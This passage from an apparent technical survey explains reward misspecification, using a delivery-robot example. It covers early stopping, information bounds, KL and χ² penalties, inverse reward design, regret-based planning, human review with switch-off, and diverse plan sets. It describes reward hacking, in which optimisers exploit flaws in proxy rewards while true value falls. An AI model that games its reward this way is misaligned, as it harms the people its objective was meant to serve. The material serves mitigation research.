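| Grids beside a cliff | 44% | 42–44% |

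Some runs lost almost everything by stopping, and one gained 62%. Among the runs that would have shown a drop without stopping, a fitted line suggests that stopping helped on average only when the drop exceeded about a fifth of the range between the worst and best policies, though the fit was loose (R² = 0.23).

A planner could lose less by getting more information when it reaches the stopping point. In an appendix, Karwowski and colleagues describe a planner that queries a better source about the true reward whenever the rule would make it stop. It receives a corrected stated reward and a smaller θ, then continues optimising. If these corrections converge on the true reward, the planner reaches the best policy under that reward after finitely many corrections.

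### How much a safe objective must contain

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy consider an agent that knows its environment and fully optimises a stated reward. That reward depends only on the outcome, which is everything the agent observes over its run. They work out how much information about the true reward the stated reward must contain for this to be safe.

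They start with an *uninformed policy*, one chosen without any information about the environment or the true reward. An example is an untrained neural network controlling a humanoid robot. The robot will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but does little harm. V₀ is the best average true value such a policy can achieve, and they think of it as the value of the world before anyone deploys an agent.

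They compare this with a capable agent that optimises an arbitrary reward and might rearrange the world into something nobody wants. The agent's average true value is at best V̄, with standard deviation σ̄, and they expect both to be close to zero on a scale where the true reward runs from −1 to 1. The *safety threshold* V† can be any value from V̄ + σ̄/2 up to V₀, and they call an average value below it catastrophic. This is a broad use of the word, because if V† is set equal to V₀, an average value even slightly worse than that of doing nothing counts as catastrophic.

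The *attainability* of an outcome is the highest probability with which any policy could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face. Let p be the attainability of the most attainable outcome, and let b = V̄ + σ̄/2. Theorem 1 states that if the agent's average true value is at least V†, then

information in the stated reward ≥ (1/p) · D(V† ‖ b).

The information is the number of bits that the stated reward carries about the true one. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For two weighted coins it is

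D(x ‖ y) = x log₂(x/y) + (1 − x) log₂((1 − x)/(1 − y)).

Suppose V† = 0.5, b = 0.01 and p is one in a million. Then D = 0.5 log₂ 50 + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.99) ≈ 2.33 bits. Multiplying by a million gives about 2.3 million bits, or roughly 290 kilobytes.

A simplified case from the paper shows where the factor of a million comes from. Suppose every outcome is either good or bad, and outcomes are divided at random into a million groups. Only one group will be attainable, and the designers don't know which. The agent will choose the outcome with the highest stated reward in that group, so the designers have to ensure that a good outcome has the highest stated reward in about half of the groups. By chance this would happen in only 1% of them, and raising that to half takes about 2.33 bits of information per group. What the designers learn about one group doesn't help with the others, so they need that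 much information for each of the million groups.

290 kilobytes is tiny compared with the terabytes of text that language models learn from. But the size of a dataset overstates how much it reveals about what people want. When a person picks the better of two answers, the choice supplies at most one bit, so collecting 290 kilobytes would take at least 2.3 million choices, which is a lot of work but not impossible. With the same V† and b, the bound reaches a terabyte only if attainability is about 3 in 10 trillion.

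Marklund and colleagues argue that attainability is extremely low in practice. For a coding agent, one outcome is a complete record of future prompts, data and logs, which might take terabytes to write down. Any particular record is very unlikely to be attainable, so the designers would need a contingency plan listing millions or billions of safe alternatives. Marklund and colleagues conclude that the stated reward would have to contain millions or billions of terabytes.

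This estimate counts the bits in a full description of each outcome. The factor D in the theorem is closer to the number of bits needed to pick out *some* safe outcome, which can be far smaller. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, picking one out takes about ten bits, however long its record is. D reaches terabytes only if safe outcomes are an astronomically small share of all outcomes. That may be true, because most conceivable records are gibberish, but the paper doesn't establish it.

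### Whether outcomes are independent

Theorem 1 also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so if two records differ only in one time stamp, knowing that one is a disaster would reveal nothing about the other. People's preferences are not like this, and the result depends heavily on the assumption. Suppose the records include 100 coin flips that the agent can't influence. No policy can then produce a particular record with a probability above 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, so the bound becomes enormous even though nobody cares about the coins.

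Theorem 2 relaxes the assumption by sorting outcomes into cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same true reward, and the rewards of different cells are independent. A cell is attainable if the agent can bring about at least one outcome in it. The bound stays the same, except that p is now the attainability of the most attainable cell.

Marklund and colleagues argue that this hardly helps, because in a deterministic environment a cell is no easier to attain than a single outcome if similar outcomes are attainable in the same circumstances. This argument fails for the coin flips. Suppose a cell contains all the records that differ only in their flips. Each record is attainable only when the coins fall the right way, but some record in the cell is attainable however they fall, so the cell's attainability can be close to one. If the best cell has an attainability of 1 in 100, the bound in the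 earlier example drops to 233 bits.

The size of the bound therefore depends on how many kinds of outcome people would judge separately, and on how rarely each kind is attainable. A delivery robot on one estate probably faces few kinds. An agent that can rewrite the software of an electricity grid may face many more, including some that no designer has imagined. The theorem also requires that knowing which outcomes are attainable gives no information about which are good. This is doubtful where people have shaped their surroundings to suit themselves.

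### Some optimisation beats none

The same paper has a more encouraging result for agents that optimise only a little. Theorem 3 concerns an agent that chooses among policies at random, with probability

P(π) ∝ P₀(π) · exp(λ · stated value of π).

Here P₀ spreads probability evenly over the best uninformed policies, and λ is the optimisation pressure. At λ = 0 the agent picks at random from these policies, and as λ grows it concentrates on those with the highest stated value. The theorem assumes finitely many policies and outcomes, and that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in true value. Then, however little information the stated reward is allowed to contain, some stated reward within that limit and some λ above zero give an average true value greater than V₀.

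The proof uses a stated reward equal to independent noise plus a small multiple of the true reward. When λ begins to rise from zero, the average true value rises at a rate equal to that multiple times the variance in true value among the baseline policies. Since this rate is positive, a small enough amount of optimisation must help. But the proof gives no way to find a good λ when the true reward is unknown.

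It chooses the stated reward as well as the pressure, and an objective with an omission is not the true reward plus independent noise. For any given stated reward, the initial rate at which optimisation changes the true value is the average covariance between stated and true values across the baseline policies. Slight optimisation therefore helps if baseline policies with higher stated scores tend to be truly better, and does harm if they tend to be worse.

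For the delivery robot, with P₀ spread evenly over its five policies, the formula gives an average true value of 4.18 at λ = 0. The average peaks at 5.58 near λ = 0.7, falls to 5.47 at λ = 10, and approaches 5.5 as λ grows without limit. Most of the improvement comes from avoiding policy E. Even the best λ does worse than choosing C or D, which average 6, because the formula always gives A more weight than either of them.

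### Penalties for leaving a trusted policy

Developers of language models often limit optimisation with a penalty for departing from a *base policy*, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard form, which is to maximise

average reward − β · KL(new policy ‖ base policy).

A larger β keeps the new policy closer to the base.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, explain when such a penalty protects the true reward. They assume that the stated and true rewards have a correlation c above zero over the states and actions that the base policy visits. They measure how far the new policy has moved with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence between the two occupancy measures, which is the average of ρ_new/ρ_base − 1 over the states and actions that the new policy visits. With each reward scaled by its standard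 deviation under the base policy, they prove that

true improvement ≥ (1/c) · (stated improvement − √((1 − c²) · χ²)).

Suppose c = 0.6 and the stated reward has improved by one standard deviation. If χ² = 1, the true reward has improved by at least (1 − 0.8)/0.6 ≈ 0.33. If the same improvement required a χ² of 4, the bound is −1, so the true reward may have fallen. The penalty can be weaker when the correlation is stronger.

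The χ² divergence is infinite if the new policy does anything that the base policy never does. If the base policy copies human couriers who never cross the gardens, the divergence penalty rules out the delivery robot's policies A and B, even though nobody has told the planner about flower beds. But couriers who are careful with gardens may still be noisy, and the penalty would not make the robot quieter than they are.

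Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties in five settings, three of them adapted from Pan and colleagues. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. In the insulin setting, the true reward is the patient's health and the stated reward is cost, the reverse of Pan and colleagues' version.

| Setting | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy | Trained on the true reward |
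|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In every setting, unpenalised optimisation did worse than the base policy, and the χ² penalty did better. In the insulin setting, a penalty on actions was not enough. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time looks almost the same action by action, but the patient's blood sugar gradually drifts out of the healthy range. A penalty on occupancy catches this drift. (For a chatbot that gives one answer at a time, the two penalties are equivalent.)

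In the epidemic setting, where the stated reward omits political cost, the χ² penalty closed only 11% of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward. It closed more than 80% in the traffic and insulin settings. In the epidemic setting, the penalty prevented the harm but achieved little of the possible gain. This is one simulation, but the result is plausible because staying close to the base policy gives the planner no information about what the reward omits.

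These figures also somewhat overstate how well the method works, because each is for the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that designers who don't know the true reward cannot choose the strength this way. They also found that the method often estimated occupancy too crudely, so some policies still visited states the base policy never reached.

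A KL penalty can also fail to prevent a policy from exploiting rare but extreme errors in the stated reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that if such errors are common enough ("heavy-tailed"), a policy can earn an arbitrarily high stated reward while being no better than the base. Suppose the base policy has a one-in-a-trillion chance of giving an answer that the stated reward overrates by a million. A new policy that gives this answer one time in a thousand raises its average stated reward by 1,000, but its KL divergence from the base is only about 0.02, while its χ² divergence is about a million. Kwa et al. also measured existing reward models, and the errors appeared to be light-tailed, in which case a KL penalty can work, but they warn that future rewards may differ.

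The base policy also has to be reasonably good. If it is poor, a strong penalty keeps the new policy poor and a weak one lets it exploit the stated reward, as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) explains. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), lowering the penalty weight β in stages during training worked better than keeping it fixed, but periodically making the current model the new base worked better still. Some developers now train models to reason without a KL penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites examples of this and describes the penalty as a "last-resort hedge" that limits the damage without correcting the reward.

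### Watching a fuller score

Stopping training early is simpler than adding a penalty, but without a value for θ the designers need another way to decide when to stop. They can save a copy of the policy at regular intervals, score each copy, and keep the best one. The score should cover more than the stated objective, and it can be one that takes too much time or computation to run at every training step. Yang and colleagues' stronger judge could have been used this way, since its score began to fall while the training score was still rising.

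Using the fuller score to choose the best of a few dozen saved copies optimises that score far less than training on it would, so the planner is less likely to exploit the score's flaws. The copies should be closely spaced in training, because the true value can collapse suddenly, as it did in Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation. It also makes sense to continue training a little past the apparent peak, in case the dip is only noise.

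The fuller score still has to cover what the stated objective leaves out. If the delivery robot's designers add a noise meter to their tests, policy A scores 9 and looks best, which is wrong if the residents care about their flower beds. If they inspect the gardens instead, C scores 9 and A only 2. Residents who watched a full day of deliveries could object to the noise or the damage to the gardens, even if nobody had thought to measure it.

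## Making a single policy safer

Stopping early and staying close to a trusted policy both limit how far a planner pursues its stated objective. Designers can also have the planner take that objective less literally.

### The stated reward as evidence

People usually write a reward function with certain situations in mind and adjust it until the machine behaves well in them. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore argues that a planner should treat the reward as evidence of what its designers want in those situations only. In the paper's example, a designer expects a robot to meet grass and dirt, and rewards it for reaching a target quickly while keeping off the grass. In use, the robot also meets lava. The stated reward has no penalty for lava, but a reward with a heavy penalty would have led to the same behaviour in testing, so the designer's choice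 is not evidence that lava is safe to cross or that it isn't.

They assume that a reward is a weighted sum of *features*, such as the number of steps on grass. Let w* be the true weights, w̃ the stated weights, and φ̃ the average feature totals when the robot follows the stated reward in the training setting. The designer writes w̃ with probability

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β · w*·φ̃).

Designers are thus more likely to write rewards that lead to truly good behaviour in training, and β measures how reliably they do so. Bayes' rule turns this around to give the probability of each possible true reward:

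P(w* | w̃) ∝ P(w*) · exp(β · w*·φ̃) / Z(w*).

P(w*) is the prior probability of w*, and Z(w*) is the sum of the exponential term over every reward the designer might have written. The training setting has no lava, so the lava total is zero whatever reward the designer writes, and the lava weight drops out of both the exponential and Z. The planner's uncertainty about lava therefore doesn't change.

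Computing Z exactly is impractical because each term requires solving a separate planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues either estimate Z from a sample of possible rewards or pretend that the designer demonstrated the training behaviour β times, which lets them apply inverse reinforcement learning, a standard way to infer rewards from demonstrations.

The planner also has to act on its uncertainty, so the method draws a sample of possible true rewards and has the robot plan for the worst of them at each step. Maximising the average reward would ignore the uncertainty, because it is the same as planning with the average weights. Which reward is worst depends on where each one has its zero, so the method sets the zero at the average behaviour in training. When the robot is unsure, it then tends to behave much as it did in training.

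The experiments used grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps included 5% lava. In the easier versions, the robot had separate features for the terrain types. In one of these, two sensors agreed throughout training, but one registered lava as the target and the other registered it as grass. In the harder versions, the robot received 50 raw measurements for each square and had no feature for lava. The cautious robot generally avoided the lava, while one that took the reward literally often drove into it. Both did worse when the designer based the reward on the output of a terrain classifier, which sometimes mistook lava for the target.

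The experiments used a simulated designer and small maps. The method makes a robot avoid good surprises as well as bad ones, so the robot would steer around a pot of gold that was missing from the training maps. The method can infer the true reward only if its list of possible rewards contains that reward or a close approximation.

The assumption that the designer got the training setting roughly right is a more serious problem for omissions. Suppose the delivery robot's designers tested it on the housing estate itself and could have written a reward leading to any of the five policies. They wrote the one that leads to A, without having thought about flower beds or noise. If flower beds matter, A is worth 2 and C is worth 9, so with β = 1 the formula gives the designers less than a 0.1% chance of writing that reward. If noise matters, A is the best policy and the chance is 51%. A planner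 that starts with even odds therefore assigns a 99.8% probability to the residents caring about noise, and it drives over the flower beds.

If they had tested the robot in an empty car park, where no policy could damage a garden or disturb a neighbour, the odds would have stayed even. Inverse reward design therefore protects against things that were absent during testing, but it can treat an oversight during testing as approval.

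### Planning for the worst case

If the planner has a list of possible true objectives but no reliable probabilities for them, it can choose the policy with the highest worst-case value or the one with the lowest worst-case *regret*. Regret is the true value of the best available policy minus the true value of the policy used.

| Policy | Worst true value | Regret if flower beds matter | Regret if noise matters | Worst regret |
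|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| B | 1.9 | 7.1 | 0.1 | 7.1 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| D | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| E | −2 | 11 | 11 | 11 |

Both rules choose D. C has the same average true value, but it does badly if noise matters.

The rules can favour different policies when one possibility is bad under every policy. Suppose the residents might instead dislike having a robot on their streets at all, which would lower the value of policies A to D by 13 and of E by 4, because E goes out less. The true values under this third possibility are −3, −3.1, −4, −5 and −1. E now has the best worst case, at −2, although it is by far the worst policy if flower beds or noise matter. D still has the lowest worst regret, at 4, compared with 11 for E. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, prefer regret because it penalises a policy only when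 another policy would have done better under the same reward.

In an introduction to planning with uncertain models, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) illustrates how a planner can sometimes do better by randomising. Without D, the best worst case for a single policy would be 3, from C. A robot that used A with probability 6/13 and C otherwise would average 5.77 under either possibility. This protects only the average, because on any given day the robot would still use either the damaging policy or the noisy one. With D available, no mixture of the five policies has a better worst case than D's 6.

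### What it costs to compute

A policy's value is a linear function of the reward, so if linear constraints describe the possible rewards, finding the one under which a given policy does worst is a linear program. In *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018) prove that a planner can find the policy with the best worst case in polynomial time. They count a reward as possible if an expert's behaviour is within some tolerance of optimal under it.

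In one example, two rewards are possible. The expert's policy earns 100 under one and 70 under the other, and the only alternative earns 90 under both. The planner does not aim to copy the expert, so it chooses the alternative. It can also combine experts who worked in different places, as long as the underlying reward and the features are the same.

Regret is harder to compute because the best policy, against which regret is measured, changes with the reward. The worst regret always occurs at a corner of the set of possible rewards, but the number of corners can grow exponentially. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Oh and Kim, 2012) cites a proof by Xu and Mannor that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time.

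Regan and Boutilier's method avoids listing all the corners:

1. Find the policy with the lowest worst regret over a short list of rewards. This is a linear program.
2. Search the whole set for the reward under which that policy has the most regret.
3. If this regret is higher than the one from step 1, add the reward to the list and repeat. Otherwise, the policy is optimal.

Step 2 takes most of the time because it needs a yes-or-no variable for every state-action pair. The exact version was practical only for small MDPs. An approximation that let these variables take fractional values had an average error well below 10%.

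Oh and Kim instead look for every policy that is best under some possible reward. There can be up to |A|^|S| of these, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. In a test with 64 states and five actions, there were about 10,700 on average. Their approximate method found about 840 of them in 33 seconds, enough to bring the worst regret within 1% of the minimum.

The problem is much easier when designers have only a few possible rewards in mind, the transition probabilities are known and the policy can randomise. In that case, the planner solves one ordinary planning problem for each reward, then the linear program in step 1.

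Even a short list can be hard to handle if the policy can't randomise and the transition probabilities may also vary. Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) prove in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* that finding the best single policy is then NP-hard. Their new exact solver can prepare several policies at once, but they also tested it on finding just one. With five minutes per problem, it proved its answer optimal on nine of 13 test problems, compared with three for an earlier exact method. One of the nine, with 501 states and 18 possible sets of repair costs, took nine seconds.

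A common shortcut is to find the best policy for each possible model, test each one on all the models, and keep the one whose worst regret is lowest. In Lutz and colleagues' tests, this matched the new solver on five of the 13 problems. For the delivery robot, the shortcut would compare only A, which is best if noise matters, and C, which is best if flower beds matter. It would choose C, whose worst regret is 6. It would never consider D, because D is a compromise that isn't best in either case.

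*Flexible Near Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses regret to give people a choice of actions instead of a fixed plan. In each situation, its planner recommends as many actions as it can while keeping the loss within a limit, whichever of them people take.

### Narrowing the possibilities with questions

Regan and Boutilier also use regret to decide what to ask. Their planner starts with upper and lower limits on the reward for each state-action pair, then asks yes-or-no questions such as "is this reward at least 5?" It asks about pairs whose limits are far apart and that occur often under either its current policy or the alternative policy that gives the current one its largest regret.

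On random problems with 50 unknown rewards, the planner found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. About 68% of the original uncertainty, measured by the total distance between the limits, remained at that point but no longer affected the choice of policy. In a larger problem about allocating computing resources to servers, with 900 state-action pairs, regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered only 12% of the pairs.

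These questions can also reveal an omission, because they concern situations rather than listed attributes. A resident asked to value "driving between the houses at seven in the morning" can consider noise even if nobody has listed it. This works only if the description includes the details that matter. In these experiments a program answered every question correctly, but people find it hard to put numbers on their preferences.

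### When nobody can list the possibilities

D's guarantee covers only flower beds and noise. If the residents care about privacy and the robot's camera records their windows, D's low worst-case regret over the other two possibilities does not protect them.

Liu and colleagues plan for a much broader set, which contains every reward that has a given correlation c with the stated reward over the behaviour of a trusted base policy. They prove that

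true improvement ≥ c · (stated improvement) − √(1 − c²) · √(χ² − (stated improvement)²),

with rewards in standard deviations and χ² measuring how far the new policy has moved from the base, as in Laidlaw and colleagues' bound. For c = 0.6, a stated improvement of 1 and χ² = 1, the new bound guarantees a true improvement of 0.6, where the earlier one guaranteed only 0.33. The new bound is higher because it does not penalise the part of the move that went directly into raising the stated reward.

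In tests adapted from Pan and colleagues' simulations, policies trained to maximise this bound had better worst cases than policies trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty. Liu and colleagues also tried a version that considered only weighted sums of listed features. It did best when the list was complete but got worse when scored on features missing from training, whereas the general version barely got worse. A detailed list of possible objectives can therefore give false confidence if an item is missing.

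The broader set still depends on a guess, because the designers must choose c without knowing the true reward. Liu and colleagues found no principled way to do this, so they tried several values and kept the one whose policy performed best in the worst case. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin.

### Leaving unmentioned things alone

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the robot causes harm by lowering unmentioned attributes to free resources for the mentioned ones. Designers could forbid this by requiring the robot to keep every unmentioned attribute at its starting level. By Proposition 2 of their paper, if the stated objective gives the true value of the mentioned attributes when the unmentioned ones are at their starting levels, then the stated and true values are equal in every state the robot may enter, so any gain in one is a gain in the other.

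The gain depends on how many spare resources the ranking system has. When the system starts with all four attributes at 3, the ban lets it put its spare resources into revenue and quality, and stops it just before it would begin to do harm. But if it starts with revenue and quality at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, it is already using all its resources, so under the ban it stays at a true value of 16, although 20 is possible.

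A strict ban on both noise and flower bed damage would rule out all five of the delivery robot's policies. C never damages a flower bed but is noisy, and the other four cause some of both harms. Allowing up to 2 units of each harm would leave only D.

A penalty is less rigid than a ban. Suppose the planner subtracts λ times the sum of the two costs from each stated score. It chooses A when λ is below 1/3, C when λ is between 1/3 and 1/2, and D when λ is above 1/2. At λ = 1/2, the penalised score equals the average true value, and C and D tie.

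All these calculations use the cost columns, which the designers don't have. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to make a robot avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes. Earlier researchers proposed limiting the robot's effect on the world as a whole, for instance by penalising differences between the world with the robot and the world without it. But the robot is meant to make some differences, such as putting a parcel on a doorstep and saving a resident the drive to the depot. Someone still has to decide which changes count and how to compare their sizes, and that measure can also omit an attribute that nobody thought of.

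### Revising the objective as the work goes on

People can also change the objective while the robot works. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's interactive model, a person checks the state of the world at regular intervals, then keeps the objective, replaces it or switches the robot off.

This guarantees nothing if the robot can be arbitrarily wasteful. It might destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before the first review. With such a robot, the safest choice is to switch it off immediately and gain nothing (Proposition 3).

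Theorem 3 assumes an *efficient* robot, which changes the world only as much as it needs to increase its stated score. It may reduce diversity, but only to free resources for revenue or quality. The stated objective must include the attributes with the highest sensitivities, meaning those that give the most true value per unit of resources, and treat the other attributes as fixed at their current levels. Any efficient increase in the stated score then increases the true value, as long as the world stays close enough to where it started.

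In the ranking example, an attribute at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). With revenue and quality at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, the sensitivities are 1/2 and 1/14, so the designers should put revenue and quality in the objective. When revenue and quality reach 5, all four sensitivities are equal, and the designers should stop the system. If they let revenue and quality reach 6, diversity and well-being become more sensitive and should replace them in the objective.

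By Proposition 4, the robot's speed multiplied by the time between reviews must be less than the distance over which Theorem 3 holds. Suppose revenue and quality have reached 4, where the true value is 19.66, and are rising by 0.5 a week. After three weeks they are at 5.5 and the true value is 19.89, so a review would show an improvement. After four weeks they are at 6 and the true value is 19.48, which is lower than at the start. If revenue and quality start at 4.9 instead, the true value peaks and falls back to its starting level in less than three days. Reviews must therefore become more frequent, or the robot must slow down, as it approaches the best state.

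Theorem 3 does not give the size of the improvement. By Proposition 5, the designers can reach the optimum by combining revision with a ban. In each round, they mention only the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the robot must leave all others unchanged. In the ranking example, the first round could trade diversity for revenue. Unlike the original objective, this round's objective includes the attribute that the system is giving up, so the system stops when both reach 5. A second round does the same for well-being and quality, and the true value reaches its maximum of 20.

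The proofs assume that people know which attributes matter most at each review, including those outside the current objective. That is realistic when designers know about community well-being but can't put everything into one objective. The proofs don't help when designers have never thought of an attribute such as noise, unless someone notices it at a review. The robot must also leave people free to revise the objective.

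Some harm remains after a policy is revised. Suppose the delivery company runs A for a week, hears complaints about the gardens, switches to C, hears complaints about noise and settles on D. It has found a good compromise in two weeks, but that does not bring back the roses killed under A.

### Asking what people expected

Mechergui and Sreedharan start from the behaviour people expected when they wrote the reward. They express each expectation as a limit on occupancy, the share of time the robot spends in a place. For example, "stay out of the flower beds" means that occupancy of the flower beds is zero, and "reach the depot" means that occupancy of the depot is above zero.

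In this account, a person chooses a reward by imagining what the robot will do with it, based on their beliefs about the robot and its surroundings. The reward is misspecified if some policy that is optimal in the robot's actual situation violates one of the person's expectations. There may be no reward that works in both the person's model and the real situation, as the switch example shows, so the robot tries to satisfy the expectations directly.

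Their algorithm handles places to avoid and places to visit. It assumes that the robot knows the person's model and that the person expected the robot to behave optimally in it. If any policy that is optimal in that model enters a place, the person can't have wanted the robot to avoid it, so the places they *might* want it to avoid are those that no optimal policy enters. Similarly, the places they might want it to visit are those that every optimal policy visits. The algorithm finds both groups with linear programs.

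The robot then looks for a policy that works in the real environment, avoids every place in the first group and visits every place in the second. If it finds one, it needs no questions. Otherwise, another linear program identifies places where the requirements conflict, and the robot asks about them: "do I need to avoid this?" or "do I need to visit this?" It removes the requirements that turn out to be unnecessary and tries again until it finds a policy or shows that none exists. (As printed, the constraint for places to visit holds for every policy, so it needs a small positive minimum to have any effect.)

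Suppose the delivery robot's designers believed that a continuous hedge surrounded the gardens. No policy in their model crosses a flower bed, so the algorithm lists the beds as places they might want the robot to avoid. When the robot finds a gap in the hedge, it stays out, or asks first if it has no other way through. But if the designers knew about the gap and forgot about the flowers, policy A is also optimal in their model. The algorithm then treats the beds as allowed, which is the same mistake that inverse reward design makes when an omission was present in testing. Noise is also a problem because the algorithm asks about places, and the same street can be quiet or loud.

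Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on five kinds of grid world in which the person's model was slightly wrong. For example, the person might not know about a moving walkway or might be wrong about where the obstacles are. The average number of questions ranged from 1.4 on a 5-by-5 grid to about 14 on an 11-by-11 grid, and average running times from 3 seconds to just under 4 minutes. Another method, which chooses questions by minimax regret, solved none of the problems within 30 minutes because it had to work through too many candidate policies.

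They also report that inverse reward design violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average, while their own algorithm is guaranteed to violate none. We can learn little about the original method from this comparison, because they replaced its probabilities with a simple rule that rewarded every place in one group and penalised every place in the other, and only their own algorithm could ask questions. The guarantee also requires the robot to have the person's model exactly right. It did in the tests, where a program that knew the correct answers replied to its questions.

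## Computing a small set of different, near-optimal policies

When a planner produces a single policy, someone has to decide in advance how the robot should treat things nobody has mentioned. Ghasemi and colleagues postpone that decision by letting the residents choose from several policies, which helps only if the policies differ in ways the residents care about. A and B would be a poor pair for the delivery robot because both cross the gardens. But the planner has no information about gardens or noise, so it has to measure how policies differ without using what people value.

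### Comparing plans step by step

If nothing is random, a plan is just a list of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. For this case, Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2012), in *Generating Diverse Plans to Handle Unknown and Partially Known User Preferences*, define three distances, each running from 0 to 1:

- The *action distance* is the share of actions that appear in only one of the two plans, out of all the actions in either.
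- The *state distance* compares the two plans' states one step at a time. Each state is a set of facts, and the distance between two states is the share of those facts that hold in only one of them. The planner averages this over the steps. If one plan is longer, each extra step counts as completely different.
- The *causal-link distance* is the share of causal links that appear in only one plan. A causal link records that one action makes a fact true and a later action needs it, as when unlocking a gate lets the robot drive through.

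In one example, two plans share two actions and each has one action of its own. They share two of four distinct actions, so their action distance is 0.5. Their causal-link distance is slightly larger, at 4/7. A third plan has no actions in common with the first, so their action distance is 1, but both plans make some of the same facts true along the way, so their state distance is only 13/18.

Each distance can be large even when two plans differ trivially. If a depot has two identical trucks, a plan that uses only the first truck has an action distance of 1 from a plan that uses only the second. The state distance is sensitive to timing. Suppose one robot visits ten places in order, and another waits one step before following the same route. If the states record only position, the robots are in different places at every step after the start, so the state distance is also 1. Causal links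 are ambiguous when two actions could supply the same fact. Nguyen and colleagues' program keeps whichever link its solver assigns, so two identical lists of actions can count as different.

*Behaviour Planning* (2024) objects that the distance between two plans is a single number, which can't explain why they differ. It has a modeller describe the kinds of difference that count. *From Stories to Cities to Games* (2026) then defines the planner's task as finding a set of plans with as many distinct behaviours as possible. Swapping identical trucks doesn't add a behaviour if the modeller leaves trucks out of the description. But if the description omits noise and everything related to it, the difference between a quiet plan and a loud one doesn't count either.

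Nguyen and colleagues assume that people are less likely to value two plans equally when the plans have different actions, states or links. They illustrate why this would help with five plans, two of which are a person's joint favourites, two of which rank next, and one of which is last. If the planner picks two plans of the same rank at random, the chance of including a favourite is 1/2. If it picks two of different ranks, the chance is 3/4. But a planner that ignored rank altogether would include a favourite 7 times in 10, so insisting on different ranks gains only five percentage points here. (When the planner knows which attributes matter but not their weights, they judge a set by the expected value of its best plan instead.)

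### Finding plans that are far enough apart

In the main experiment, the planner GP-CSP had to find k plans, every two of them at least a distance d apart. The experiment used six logistics problems, with d between 0.01 and 0.95. GP-CSP turns each problem into variables and rules about which values can go together, and the minimum distance becomes an extra rule.

Searching for all k plans at once worked poorly. GP-CSP solved many more cases when it found one plan, then a second far enough from the first, and so on. However, an unlucky early choice can make a later plan impossible. The table gives the results of this one-at-a-time search. The last three columns show how far apart the plans were by each measure, relative to the distance the planner enforced.

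| Distance enforced | Combinations of d and k solved | Diversity relative to random search | By actions | By states | By causal links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 237 | 4.25 times | 1 | 1.26 | 1.98 |
| States | 462 | 7.31 times | 0.49 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Causal links | 565 | 2.79 times | 0.46 | 0.94 | 1 |

Plans that differed in their actions usually differed even more in their states and causal links, but the reverse was not true. The action distance is therefore the most demanding of the three distances, which explains why the planner solved the fewest combinations with it. It is probably also the best choice for designers who have no idea what people care about, provided that interchangeable trucks count as the same truck.

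The comparison with random search is too favourable to the method, because it sets the largest distance the method could enforce, usually with just two plans, against random search's average distance over sets of various sizes. Even so, random search did better in three of the 18 comparisons. But it was much slower, taking 6,106 seconds per plan on the hardest problem, while the planner with a distance rule took between 179 and 232.

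Nguyen and colleagues also adapted a faster planner, LPG, to larger problems. They noticed that some pairs of plans differed mainly because one plan had many extra actions, which could make it much worse than the other, so they required each plan to contribute at least d/γ of the difference. With d = 0.6 and γ = 3, for example, the actions unique to each plan must account for at least 0.2 of the distance. This rule made sets somewhat harder to find. Without the rule, the planner solved 168 of 266 combinations within the time limit on the largest problem in one delivery domain, compared with 161 when γ = 3 and 139 when γ = 2.

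### Comparing long-run behaviour

When outcomes are partly random, the same policy can produce a different list of actions each time it runs. Ghasemi and colleagues therefore compare occupancy measures, using the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*:

JSD(p ‖ q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = (p + q)/2.

For occupancy measures, the KL divergence is KL(p ‖ m) = Σ p(x) log₂(p(x)/m(x)), summed over all state-action pairs x.

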